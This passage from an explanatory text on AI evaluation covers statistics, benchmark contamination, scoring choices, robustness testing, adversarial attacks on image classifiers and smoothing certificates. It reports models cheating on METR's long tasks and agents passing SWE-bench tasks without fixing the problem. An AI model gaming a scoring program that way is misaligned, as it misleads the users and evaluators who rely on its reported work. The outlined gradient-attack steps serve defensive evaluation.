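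According to the audit, finding no overlap for three other models doesn't prove that there was none. Their developers either haven't disclosed the training data or took images from the web that carry no case numbers, so there was nothing to compare. The overlap that such an audit finds is therefore a minimum. Where high overlap coincides with high accuracy, the overlap isn't necessarily the cause, since some benchmarks are easier than others.

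Some developers release their training data, and others may let evaluators search it. Evaluators can also use test items created after training ended, or private records that were never online, such as a hospital's own X-rays. New or private items rule out exact copies in the training data, but it may still contain many cases of the same kind.

Whether similarity between training and test data matters depends on the claim being tested. If a hospital wants to know how well a model reads its patients' X-rays, it has no reason to discount the score because the model learned from millions of similar ones, since that advantage will remain in daily use. Any advantage from having seen the test X-rays themselves, however, will disappear with new patients. A good score on familiar kinds of cases also doesn't support a developer's claim that a model copes with unfamiliar situations, even if the individual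 cases are new.

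## Measuring accuracy again with an independent test

Besides auditing an existing test for faults, an evaluator can run a new one. If an outsider runs the X-ray classifier on the developer's own 1,000 radiographs and also gets 92%, the developer evidently ran the model and counted the results correctly. Wrong labels and leakage remain possible, because both tests use the same data. Testing on new radiographs from the same three hospitals can also show whether luck or leakage inflated the original score. Testing on radiographs from the buyer's hospital measures accuracy on the buyer's own patients, although a lower score there could have several causes.

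### Sampling error

If an evaluator draws $n$ cases at random and the model gets a share $a$ of them right, the standard error of that share is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of an accuracy score is roughly how much the score would vary between random samples of the same size. In about 95% of samples, the true accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score.

In the earlier example, a model's accuracy at a new hospital was 63% under label shift and 78% under covariate shift. If doctors diagnose 100 randomly chosen patients and the model is right about 70 of them, the standard error is 4.6 points and the margin of error is about 9 points either way. A score of 70 is consistent with both assumptions, but most scores would favour one. If the hospital concludes that the accuracy is 78% when the model gets at least 71 patients right, and 63% otherwise, it would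 be wrong about 6% of the time if the true accuracy is 63% and about 4% of the time if it is 78%. Halving the margin of error would take 400 patients.

Two properly run tests of the same model can therefore give different results. If the classifier scores 87% on 100 new radiographs from the developer's hospitals, chance could explain the 5-point difference from 92%, because the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points. With 1,000 new radiographs, the margin would be under 3 points, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce a 5-point difference.

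*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this reasoning to language models by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. Few benchmarks choose their questions at random. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks, nearly all from 2020 to 2024. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When questions are handpicked, the standard error is at best a rough minimum for the uncertainty about the model's wider skill.

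The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If 100 radiographs come from 25 patients, and the classifier gets each patient's four images either all right or all wrong, the sample is effectively 25 cases and the margin is 18 points rather than 9. Reading tests have the same problem when many questions concern one passage. Miller measured the effect on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ordinary formula gave Anthropic's models a standard error of 0.44 points. For every pair of questions about the same passage, Miller's correction adds the product of their deviations from the average score, so it grows when a model tends to get them right or wrong together. It raised the standard error to 1.34 points, about what 1,000 independent questions would give.

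Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. With $K$ runs per question, the standard error satisfies

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac1n\left(\text{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right),$$

where $x$ is the model's chance of getting a question right and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single answer's score. More runs reduce only the second term, because they add no new questions. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the two variances 1/12 and 1/6. With 100 questions, the margin is then 9.8 points after one run and 6.2 after ten, and it can't fall below 5.7. An evaluator who counted the ten runs as 1,000 separate questions would wrongly report 3.1.

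Miller advises against reducing the randomness of a model's answers just to make its score vary less. With less randomness, a model that answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time might answer it correctly every time, so the evaluator would be measuring different behaviour.

### Comparing two models on the same cases

Suppose a rival classifier gets 90% of the same 1,000 radiographs right. If we treat the two scores as coming from separate samples, the margin for the difference is 2.5 points, and the 2-point lead could be chance. But the two classifiers agree on most images. Suppose only one of them is right on 40 images: the first classifier on 30 and the rival on 10. The margin then becomes

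$$1.96\times\frac{\sqrt{40-20^2/1000}}{1000}=0.012,$$

or 1.2 points, and the lead is larger than the margin. McNemar's test makes the same comparison by asking how often 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10. The answer is about 0.2% of the time.

An evaluator can also calculate in advance how many questions a comparison needs. To detect a true difference of $\delta$ with 80% probability, while raising a false alarm 5% of the time, the test needs about

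$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\omega^2}{\delta^2}$$

questions, where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. Miller uses 1/9 as a plausible value, which gives 969 questions for a difference of 3 points. HumanEval, a popular programming test, has 164 questions. With the same variance, it could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points.

Small differences are common at the top of public rankings. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analysed the published results for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems described earlier, without running any models. The two leading systems had each solved 396 problems. Both had solved 378 and neither had solved 86, so they differed on only 36 problems, of which each solved 18 that the other did not.

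The researchers then applied McNemar's test to each pair of neighbours among the top thirty systems and found no detectable difference in any of the 29 pairs. Neighbours typically disagreed on 61 problems, but their totals were only one problem apart. With 61 disagreements, a lead would have to be at least 17 problems, or 3.4 points, to be detectable. A buyer therefore has little reason to prefer rank 3 to rank 4, although, as Liu and colleagues point out, the lack of a detectable difference doesn't prove that two systems are equally good. On a larger version of the benchmark with 2,294 problems and more varied systems, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs did differ detectably.

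### Why scores drop on a new test

A model can score lower on a new version of a test for several possible reasons. Each would produce a different pattern of results across models, so an evaluator learns more by testing many models than by testing one.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Chance | The drop is within the margin of error |
| Overfitting to the old test through reuse | Models that developers tuned more heavily on the old test drop more, and further gains on the old test bring smaller gains on the new one |
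| Contamination | Models that could have trained on the old items drop, but models from before their publication don't |
| Harder new items | Old and new models all drop, and the size of the drop depends on how the evaluator chose the items |

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known replication. Researchers had been using the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests for about ten years, often tuning their models on the test images. Recht and colleagues collected new images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedures to build new tests, with 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best model on the old ImageNet test dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The margin of error was about 1 point, so chance can't explain the drop.

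Overfitting to the old test also explains the results poorly. The models' ranking hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.1 extra points on the new one (1.7 for CIFAR-10). Heavy overfitting would have made the gain on the new test smaller than one point. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the old test might still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

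Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. Paid workers had looked at candidate images and selected those that showed a named object, such as a throne. The researchers used these candidates to build three versions of the new ImageNet test. When they matched the share of workers selecting each image to the shares in the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 percentage points lower than on the original. It was 3.2 points lower when at least 70% of workers had to have selected each image, and 2.1 points higher when the researchers used the images selected most often. They had removed wrongly labelled images from all three versions, so the choice among correctly labelled images changed accuracy by about 14 points.

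The matched version was meant to be as easy as the original but turned out to be harder, and *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explained why. Recht and colleagues had used about ten workers per image, so the share who confirmed each image's label was noisy. Many of the new candidate images were unclear, but some of them got high shares by luck, and the procedure matched these with originals that really were clear. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image, the average share was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. They estimated that this bias in how the new test was built accounted for most of the 11.7-point drop, leaving only 3.6 points (±1.5) unexplained.

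Contamination is a more serious possibility for language models. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems. They called the new set GSM1k. Their checks on its difficulty make the study unusually informative:

- They showed people four old problems and one new one and asked them to find the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
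- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.
- Two language models from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

Some models nevertheless lost up to 8% in accuracy on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every size. The loss tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This correlation and the difficulty checks make partial memorisation the most likely explanation for much of the drop. The strongest models of the time lost little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models had also seen GSM8K but had learned enough arithmetic to solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved over half of the new problems.

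A more recent replication, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), has weaker controls. It tested two models on 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and on MaxxBench's altered versions, which change the requirements or starting code, for example by asking for lower-case filenames. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The drops suggest that the models were overfitted to the original tasks, but a changed requirement can also make a task harder. An evaluator could check whether the altered tasks are harder by timing programmers on both versions, or by testing a model that finished training before DeepSWE appeared.

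*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also proposes an "Anti-Hack" score, which marks a test item as wrong if the model can recite it along with its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 80% of the GSM8K test items, and its score there fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. The lower score is a conservative minimum for the model's ability, because the model might have solved many of those problems without having seen them. Fresh problems like those in GSM1k would be a better test of that ability.

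### Picking the best of many scores

Suppose a developer trains 20 variants of a model, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests them on the same 100 cases. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points. If the variants make their mistakes independently, the best of the 20 scores will average 78.6%, which is 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy. A developer who publishes only that score inflates the result by nearly 9 points on average, even without contamination. In an independent test, the winning variant would score 70% on average, and the developer might wrongly blame the drop on a difference between the two populations.

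Variants of one model usually make many of the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance and picking the highest score inflates the result less. If the 20 scores had a correlation of 0.75 with one another, the inflation would fall to about 4 points. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) gives this similarity as one reason why reusing a test may do less harm than theory suggests.

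Larger tests also help. If developers fix $N$ models before seeing any results, then with at least 95% probability all $N$ scores lie within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40N)}{2n}}$$

of the true accuracies. For a million models and 10,000 test cases, this is 3 points. But developers normally use each score to design the next model. $N$ then has to include every model they might have built in response to different scores, which can be far more than they actually built.

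*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) suggests why the effective number may still be small. An AI agent tried many ideas on the same benchmark to develop a strategy for training a language model. After the researchers compressed the strategy's description to 16 tokens (words or parts of words), it still worked equally well on held-out data. A strategy that fits into so few tokens has little room for details that work only on one test. This may help explain why improvements on old benchmarks have largely carried over to new ones.

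*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) is less reassuring about benchmarks that report results on several criteria. One common explanation for safe reuse is that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best score and ignore small changes, which are mostly noise. The paper proves that this protection is limited when users can weight the criteria as they like. Over a certain range, the penalty for reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria. The researchers also attacked snapshots of four language model benchmarks and counted how often their entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

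Picking from many comparisons causes a similar problem. Liu and colleagues compared all 435 pairs of systems in the SWE-bench top thirty. They found a detectable difference in 194 pairs when they tested each pair on its own, but in only 41 after correcting for the number of tests.

The simplest remedy is to use the tuning data to choose a variant and run only that variant on the test data. An evaluator can also keep the test hidden and limit how often each developer may submit a model. Zhang and colleagues initially withheld GSM1k and promised to release it by June 2025, or sooner if three open-source models from different families scored 95% on it. Testing a company's closed model meant sending the problems to its servers, so they kept a few more problems in reserve in case the others leaked.

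Advance registration limits the evaluator's choices. Before running the test, the evaluator publishes the model version, the source of the cases, the rules for excluding any, the measure and the score that would count as success. Readers can then see if the evaluator planned to report sensitivity but reported accuracy instead. Registration doesn't stop a developer from commissioning five evaluations and publicising only the best, unless the evaluators have agreed to publish whatever they find.

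### Choices about harness and scoring

An independent evaluator also has to decide how to run the model. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context (the text available to it as it works).

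Astra's 62.7% can be compared with other models' scores in the Standard harness. The 99.9% is evidence of what Astra can do in combination with OpenAI's software, so comparing that figure with another company's Standard score would credit the model with the software's contribution. The score from the harness closer to a buyer's own is more useful to that buyer.

Harnesses matter just as much in programming tests. Liu and colleagues compared entries that used the same model with different scaffolds, the part of the harness that supplies tools and controls the sequence of steps. With nine scaffolds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 problems, a range of 29.8 percentage points, while the top thirty entries spanned only 8.8 points. Different teams submitted the entries at different times, so the scaffold may not be the only cause of the variation. The order of some scaffolds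 also reversed when the model changed, so an evaluator can't correct for a scaffold by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

Tests of customer-service agents often use another language model to play the customer. Caban cites a study in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played that role.

Scoring rules can have even larger effects. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. It did not regard these figures as robust.

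Counting cheating as failure gives the lowest horizon, which suits a claim about how much work a user could delegate and expect the model to do as asked. Counting it as success gives the highest, which supports only a claim about how often the model can satisfy the scoring program by any means. That may interest someone studying security, but it doesn't show that the model can do the long tasks. Excluding the runs where the model cheated gives a figure in between. This is a fair estimate of honest performance only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could have solved as on those it couldn't. If it cheats mainly on tasks that are too hard for it, excluding those runs makes it look better than it is.

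Less obvious scoring faults can also change a ranking. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites earlier work which found that agents could pass 5.3% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the problem described. The fault overstated performance by only 2.3% but affected 40.9% of the leaderboard.

When people or language models grade the answers, the evaluator should report how well the graders agree. In a survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents, Caban found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. One researcher chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the proportion may not hold for the field.

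### Publishing results for each item

Most reports give a single average per test. Other researchers cannot use two averages to calculate a paired margin of error, account for questions that share a passage, or apply a different rule for cheating. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish each question with the test conditions, the model's answer and its score, wherever law and ethics allow. To show that this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 test items.

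Liu and colleagues could check the SWE-bench rankings only because the benchmark's maintainers publish a result for every problem. Even so, just 61 of the 134 entries for SWE-bench Verified had a single usable label for the model. The researchers had to standardise the model names by hand and infer each scaffold from the entry's title.

The main objection to publishing test questions is that they can end up in training data. An evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing only a code number and a right-or-wrong result for each question. Readers can then make paired comparisons, and if a second code shows which questions share a passage or patient, they can also allow for clustering. They still can't find wrong labels or judge whether the questions suit the claim, so someone independent has to inspect the hidden questions, or the evaluator has to release them once the test is no longer in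 use.

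## Testing robustness with altered inputs

An evaluator can also test robustness by altering the inputs of existing test cases in ways that shouldn't change the right answers. If the X-ray classifier finds the same cases of pneumonia after the evaluator adds noise to the radiographs, it is robust to that noise, though it may still fail on tilted images.

According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), a robustness claim needs to name the changes it covers and give a criterion for acceptable behaviour. The paper's example is an image classifier that has to keep a minimum accuracy under noise of a given strength.

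### Four kinds of change

| Change | How the evaluator makes it | What must be true of the right answer | Usual result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random corruption | Add noise, blur or similar to every input, at several strengths | An expert could still give it | Average over the changes |
| New wording or format | Rephrase the question, reorder the options or change the layout | Someone who saw only the new version would reach it | Spread of scores across versions, or the share of questions right in every version |
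| Removal of needed information | Delete the image and keep the rest | Nobody could work it out from what is left | Average, where a high score is a bad sign |
| Attack | Search for a change, within a size limit, that makes the model fail | No change within the limit could alter it | Worst case |

Corruption tests are the easiest to run. Hendrycks and Dietterich's photograph benchmark uses 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. Applying all of these to 1,000 radiographs gives 75,000 altered images, which a classifier can process quickly. Checking that the original labels are still correct takes longer. A radiologist who checks 20 images for each of the 75 combinations, at one minute per image, needs 25 hours.

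Whether an evaluator reports average or worst-case robustness can matter more than how they alter the inputs. Suppose an evaluator rewords each of 100 questions in 20 ways, and a model answers 95 questions correctly in each round of rewording. Its average robustness is 95%. Its worst-case robustness, the share of questions it answers correctly in every round, depends on how the failures are distributed. It is 95% if the model fails the same five questions each time, about 36% if the failures are independent, and 0% if the model fails a different five in each round, since it then fails every question once.

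The worst-case score can fall but never rise as the evaluator tries more changes, so it means little unless the number of changes is reported. The average score suits claims about ordinary users, who each ask a question once in their own words. It does not show how the model would handle a fraudster who can keep rephrasing a loan application until the model makes a mistake.

### Rewording the question

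Superficial changes to a prompt have produced large differences in language models' scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, scored 45 points higher with the best prompt than with the worst.

Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, which changed the instructions and the answer format but not the questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they first scored each model on the option it gave the highest probability. Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model instead wrote its answer and another language model judged whether it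 matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. People who checked samples of the answers largely agreed with the judge.

Scoring can't explain everything, however. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, also used a language model as judge, but they changed the wording of the problems themselves. One model wrote the new versions, for example by adding a persona or changing the order of the information. Another discarded any version that would lead a reader who hadn't seen the original to a different answer. This left an average of about 20 versions per problem. The table shows results for 500 problems from GSM8K, the set of school maths problems described earlier.

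| Model | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording | Right in at least one wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 99.0% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 38.2% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6% | 18.8% | 97.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 2.8% | 91.2% |

The first column of figures is the score for a single wording, so the table doesn't show how well the models would do for a typical user.

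The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Hua and colleagues mainly measured how much a model's total score varied, and a total can stay steady while individual answers change. Among the questions whose answers people checked, 27% were answered correctly with some of the 12 templates and incorrectly with others. Steady totals can reassure a buyer comparing two models, but not a user who needs the same answer to the same question.

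The worst-case figures also depend heavily on whether the rewordings kept the meaning. If each problem had 20 rewordings and 2% of all rewordings were faulty, about a third of the problems would have at least one faulty version. Thakur and colleagues did not have people check the rewordings or the scoring. When they used different models to write, check and score, the average share of problems on which rewording turned a model's right answer into a wrong one fell from 45.9% to 34.0%, although the ranking of models by fragility hardly changed. One of their examples turns a problem about the thickness of four books into a string of questions, and Phi-4 replies that it has too little information. That reply would be correct if the rewording left out the measurements, but the printed version is abridged, so readers can't check.

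Evaluators who try only one or two rewordings will miss most of the problems with unstable answers. In the same experiments, one rewording exposed 30% of the problems that the full set of rewordings exposed, five exposed 74% and ten exposed 93%. Repeating the original prompt is no substitute for rewording it. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picking out important genes gave very similar lists when given the same prompt repeatedly, but different lists for two similar prompts. Those prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference between the lists may have been legitimate.

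### Removing or swapping the image

Multimodal models take images as well as text, and many medical benchmarks are meant to test whether they can read the images. An evaluator can check whether a benchmark does this by removing the images. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026), for example, tests a model on each multiple-choice item under four conditions: with the image and the question, with only the image, with only the question, and with neither. The answer options are always included, so the last condition measures how well the model can do from the options alone.

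Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, chose 175 questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* collection. Clinicians agreed that nobody could answer these questions without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, so it kept 38% of its advantage over guessing. The researchers then changed the options.

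| Answer options | GPT-5 without the image | GPT-5 with the image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Reordered | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| All four wrong options replaced with unrelated ones | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Without the image, GPT-5 fell to chance level once the original wrong options were replaced with unrelated ones. This suggests that it had been using the options to work out the answer, or had seen the questions in training. With the image, the unrelated options made the questions easier, so the 90.9% score isn't evidence of robustness. The effect of reordering is less certain, because it amounts to a difference of ten questions and the margin of error on each score is about 7 points. But without the image, the score of every model tested this way fell after reordering.

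GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it usually declined to answer. A hospital should prefer a refusal to a confident guess, so an evaluator needs to count refusals separately from wrong answers.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) found that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks when the images were missing. This figure overstates the problem somewhat, because it includes answers that random guessing would get right. The wording of the test also matters, as GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they just left the image out.

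They also trained a small text-only model on the public practice questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. Without seeing any X-rays, it beat all the leading multimodal models on the held-out questions and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model trained to guess without images is a useful baseline for models that can see them. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), such a baseline scored 53.75%. With images, the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, a medical model, scored 48.0%, and the similarly sized Qwen3.5 scored 68.0%.

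Removing an image doesn't show whether a model uses the images it receives, because a model that refuses to answer without an X-ray might still ignore one it is given. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested this more directly by asking the same yes-or-no question about a finding after substituting another patient's X-ray. A system that read every X-ray correctly would change its answer whenever only one of the two patients had the finding, and otherwise keep it.

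Four of the systems, including one that received only the image, clearly used the radiographs. They changed 48–60% of their correct answers when the finding differed between the patients, and 18–26% when it didn't. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15% when it should have and 14% when it shouldn't have. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything, so it changed none of its answers and would have scored 100% on the part of the test in which every patient had the finding.

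Some of the systems' failures to change their answers may reflect wrong labels, since some labels came from reports. But label errors are unlikely to explain most of these failures. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Evaluators should also compare results question by question, because gains and losses can cancel out. In one comparison in *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, removing the images changed whether the answer was right on 16.3% of the questions but hardly changed the total score.

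### Attacks, and why a failed attack proves little

Adding random noise to a model's inputs is a poor test of how well it would withstand an attack, because an attacker searches for a change that makes the model fail.

1. Set a limit on the change. A common one for the small images of CIFAR-10 is 8 of the 255 brightness levels for each colour value.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each value would raise or lower the model's error.
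3. Change every value slightly in the direction that raises the error, and undo anything beyond the limit.
4. Repeat until the model gives a wrong answer or the attacker runs out of steps.

A successful attack proves that the model can fail within the limit, but a failed attack doesn't rule out that another would succeed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each of which can take up to 17 settings within the limit, so the number of allowed images can be about 3,780 digits long. No attack can try more than a tiny fraction of them. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case robustness. If a classifier is right on 60% of images under one attack and 5% under another, its worst-case robustness is at most 5%.

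Published accuracy figures for defended image classifiers have often been too high. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, describes how teams have repeatedly published defences with impressive results, only for others to break them soon afterwards. Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, an early method, and Athalye and colleagues at least partly overcame seven defences from a single 2018 conference. Croce and Hein later ran a standard set of four attacks on more than 50 defended models. They measured lower accuracy than the published figure for all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points.

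Many of these defences had blocked the search for errors without removing the errors, a problem researchers call gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Most tiny changes then have no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to tell how to change the image. The images that fool the classifier still exist, however. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient, then test the resulting images on the real system.

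An evaluator therefore has to design the attack for the defence. If the defence uses random steps, the attack has to average over many runs. One popular defence uses an image generator to clean up each input before classification. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues found errors in calculating the gradients and sampling the randomness had made this defence look strong, and that its robustness collapsed when they corrected both errors.

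A few checks can expose a faulty attack. If the attack is allowed to change images enough to turn any image into any other, accuracy should fall to zero or close to it. Running the attack for more steps shouldn't make it weaker. An attack that ignores gradients shouldn't beat one that uses them. Passing these checks doesn't prove that a defence works, but failing any of them means the reported robustness is probably too high.

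Evaluators should also try several kinds of attack. Talluri cites a study by Dai and colleagues that covered 16 defended models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths. Against the worst attack for each model, accuracy was below random guessing, even where average accuracy across attacks had improved.

### Certificates

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues established in 2019, is a well-known way to produce such a certificate.

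1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$, such as 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.
2. Make many copies of the radiograph and add fresh random noise to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Run the classifier on all the copies and report the most common answer. This voting procedure is the smoothed classifier.
4. Use the votes to calculate a lower limit $p_A$ on the probability of the most common answer and an upper limit $p_B$ on the probability of the runner-up.
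5. Calculate the radius

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the curve below it. For $p_A=0.99$ it is 2.326, and for $p_B=0.01$ it is −2.326. With $\sigma=0.5$,

$$R=0.25\times(2.326+2.326)=1.16.$$

The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every altered image whose distance from the original is less than 1.16. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

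To see why, suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance $d$. The noisy copies of the new image follow the same bell curve, shifted by $d$, so the two sets of copies overlap. Even in the worst case, the probability of the original answer is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma)$, and the probability of the runner-up is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+d/\sigma)$. The original answer remains the most probable as long as the first bound is larger than the second, which is true whenever $d<R$. In the example, both bounds reach 50% at a distance of 1.16.

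The evaluator has to estimate the two probabilities from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. To be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.99, the evaluator needs 688 copies that all get the same answer.

A radius of 1.16 is small. On a grey radiograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it covers turning one pixel from black to white, or changing every pixel by about 1.3 of the 255 brightness levels. Brightening the whole image by two levels, which nobody would notice, already falls outside the guarantee. Almost any visible tilt does too, since it moves every edge and changes many pixels at once. The smoothed classifier might cope well with these changes, but the certificate is not evidence that it would. The certificate also does not cover images from a different scanner, unless they lie within the radius.

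A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right, since a program that always answers "no pneumonia" has an unlimited radius. Evaluators therefore report certified accuracy, which is the share of test cases that the smoothed classifier gets right with at least a stated radius. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so the hospital would have to use it in place of the original, and it needs hundreds of runs per radiograph. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also hides faint signs of disease. Software faults are a further risk, and Talluri cites a test that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

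### What an audit record should contain

Owotogbe and colleagues used 74 studies to draw up 43 requirements for robustness audits, then asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". After the survey they added another requirement, on components from outside suppliers. The high agreement isn't surprising, since hardly anyone would oppose requirements such as checking data for errors. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated how well the requirements work in real audits.

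Many of them can go into a short record. The one below is for the X-ray classifier, with invented results.

| Entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| System and use | Version 2.1, threshold 0.35, flagging pneumonia for earlier reading |
| Changes | Noise, blur and tilt at three strengths each, nine changes in all |
| Data | The 1,000 radiographs from the original claim, 80 with pneumonia |
| Criterion, set in advance | Sensitivity of at least 45%, both on average and when only pneumonias found under all nine changes count |
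| Check on right answers | Two radiologists read 200 altered images and reached the original diagnosis on 194 |
| Tools | Name, version and settings of the program that altered the images |
| Result | Sensitivity 60% on unaltered images, 56% on average over the changes, 30% under all nine |
| Conclusion | Meets the average criterion and fails the worst-case one |
| Access | The auditor could run the classifier but not inspect the training data |
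| Not covered | Attacks, other scanners, children |
| Repeat the test after | A new model version, a new scanner or a serious failure in use |

An outside auditor who can run the classifier could fill in this record within a few weeks. The auditor would need the developer's cooperation to meet other requirements, such as tracing where the training data came from, assessing changes to the training method and checking whether the developer tests robustness at each stage of its work. Without this evidence, an auditor can still meet the requirement to state how limited access restricts the conclusion.

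Some requirements have no clear threshold. The data should "sufficiently cover" the relevant populations, scenarios and edge cases, and the model should be explainable enough to support the audit. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether either requirement is met. To make them usable, an auditor has to set numbers in advance, such as at least 80 pneumonia cases from each type of scanner. The list also requires the whole process to be quick and affordable, which conflicts with wide coverage, and it has no rule for deciding which takes priority.

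Finding the cause of a failure is harder still. Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to identify model-level causes such as shortcuts where relevant, but they warn that methods for explaining a model's behaviour can be unstable or misleading. A further experiment provides more direct and convincing evidence. For example, an auditor who suspects that the classifier relies on the text marker that a portable scanner prints on its images could cover the marker and run the test again.

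The list's 44 requirements don't explicitly include showing that the altered inputs still have the same right answers, so that row of the record is an addition. Without it, an auditor could follow the whole list and still mark a model down for failing questions that nobody could answer.

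## Testing generalisation on data from other distributions

To test how a model would read radiographs of children or of patients at another hospital, an evaluator needs real cases that differ from the training data in a known way. Researchers call a test made of such cases a shifted test or an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. Blurring or tilting existing radiographs can't show how the model would perform on these patients.

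### Building a shifted test

If evaluators have the training data and can train models, they can train a model on part of the data and test it on the rest.

| What the evaluator withholds | Example for the X-ray classifier | What the test is about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A site | All images from one of the three hospitals | Other patients, scanners and routines |
| A period | All images from 2025 onwards | Changes over time |
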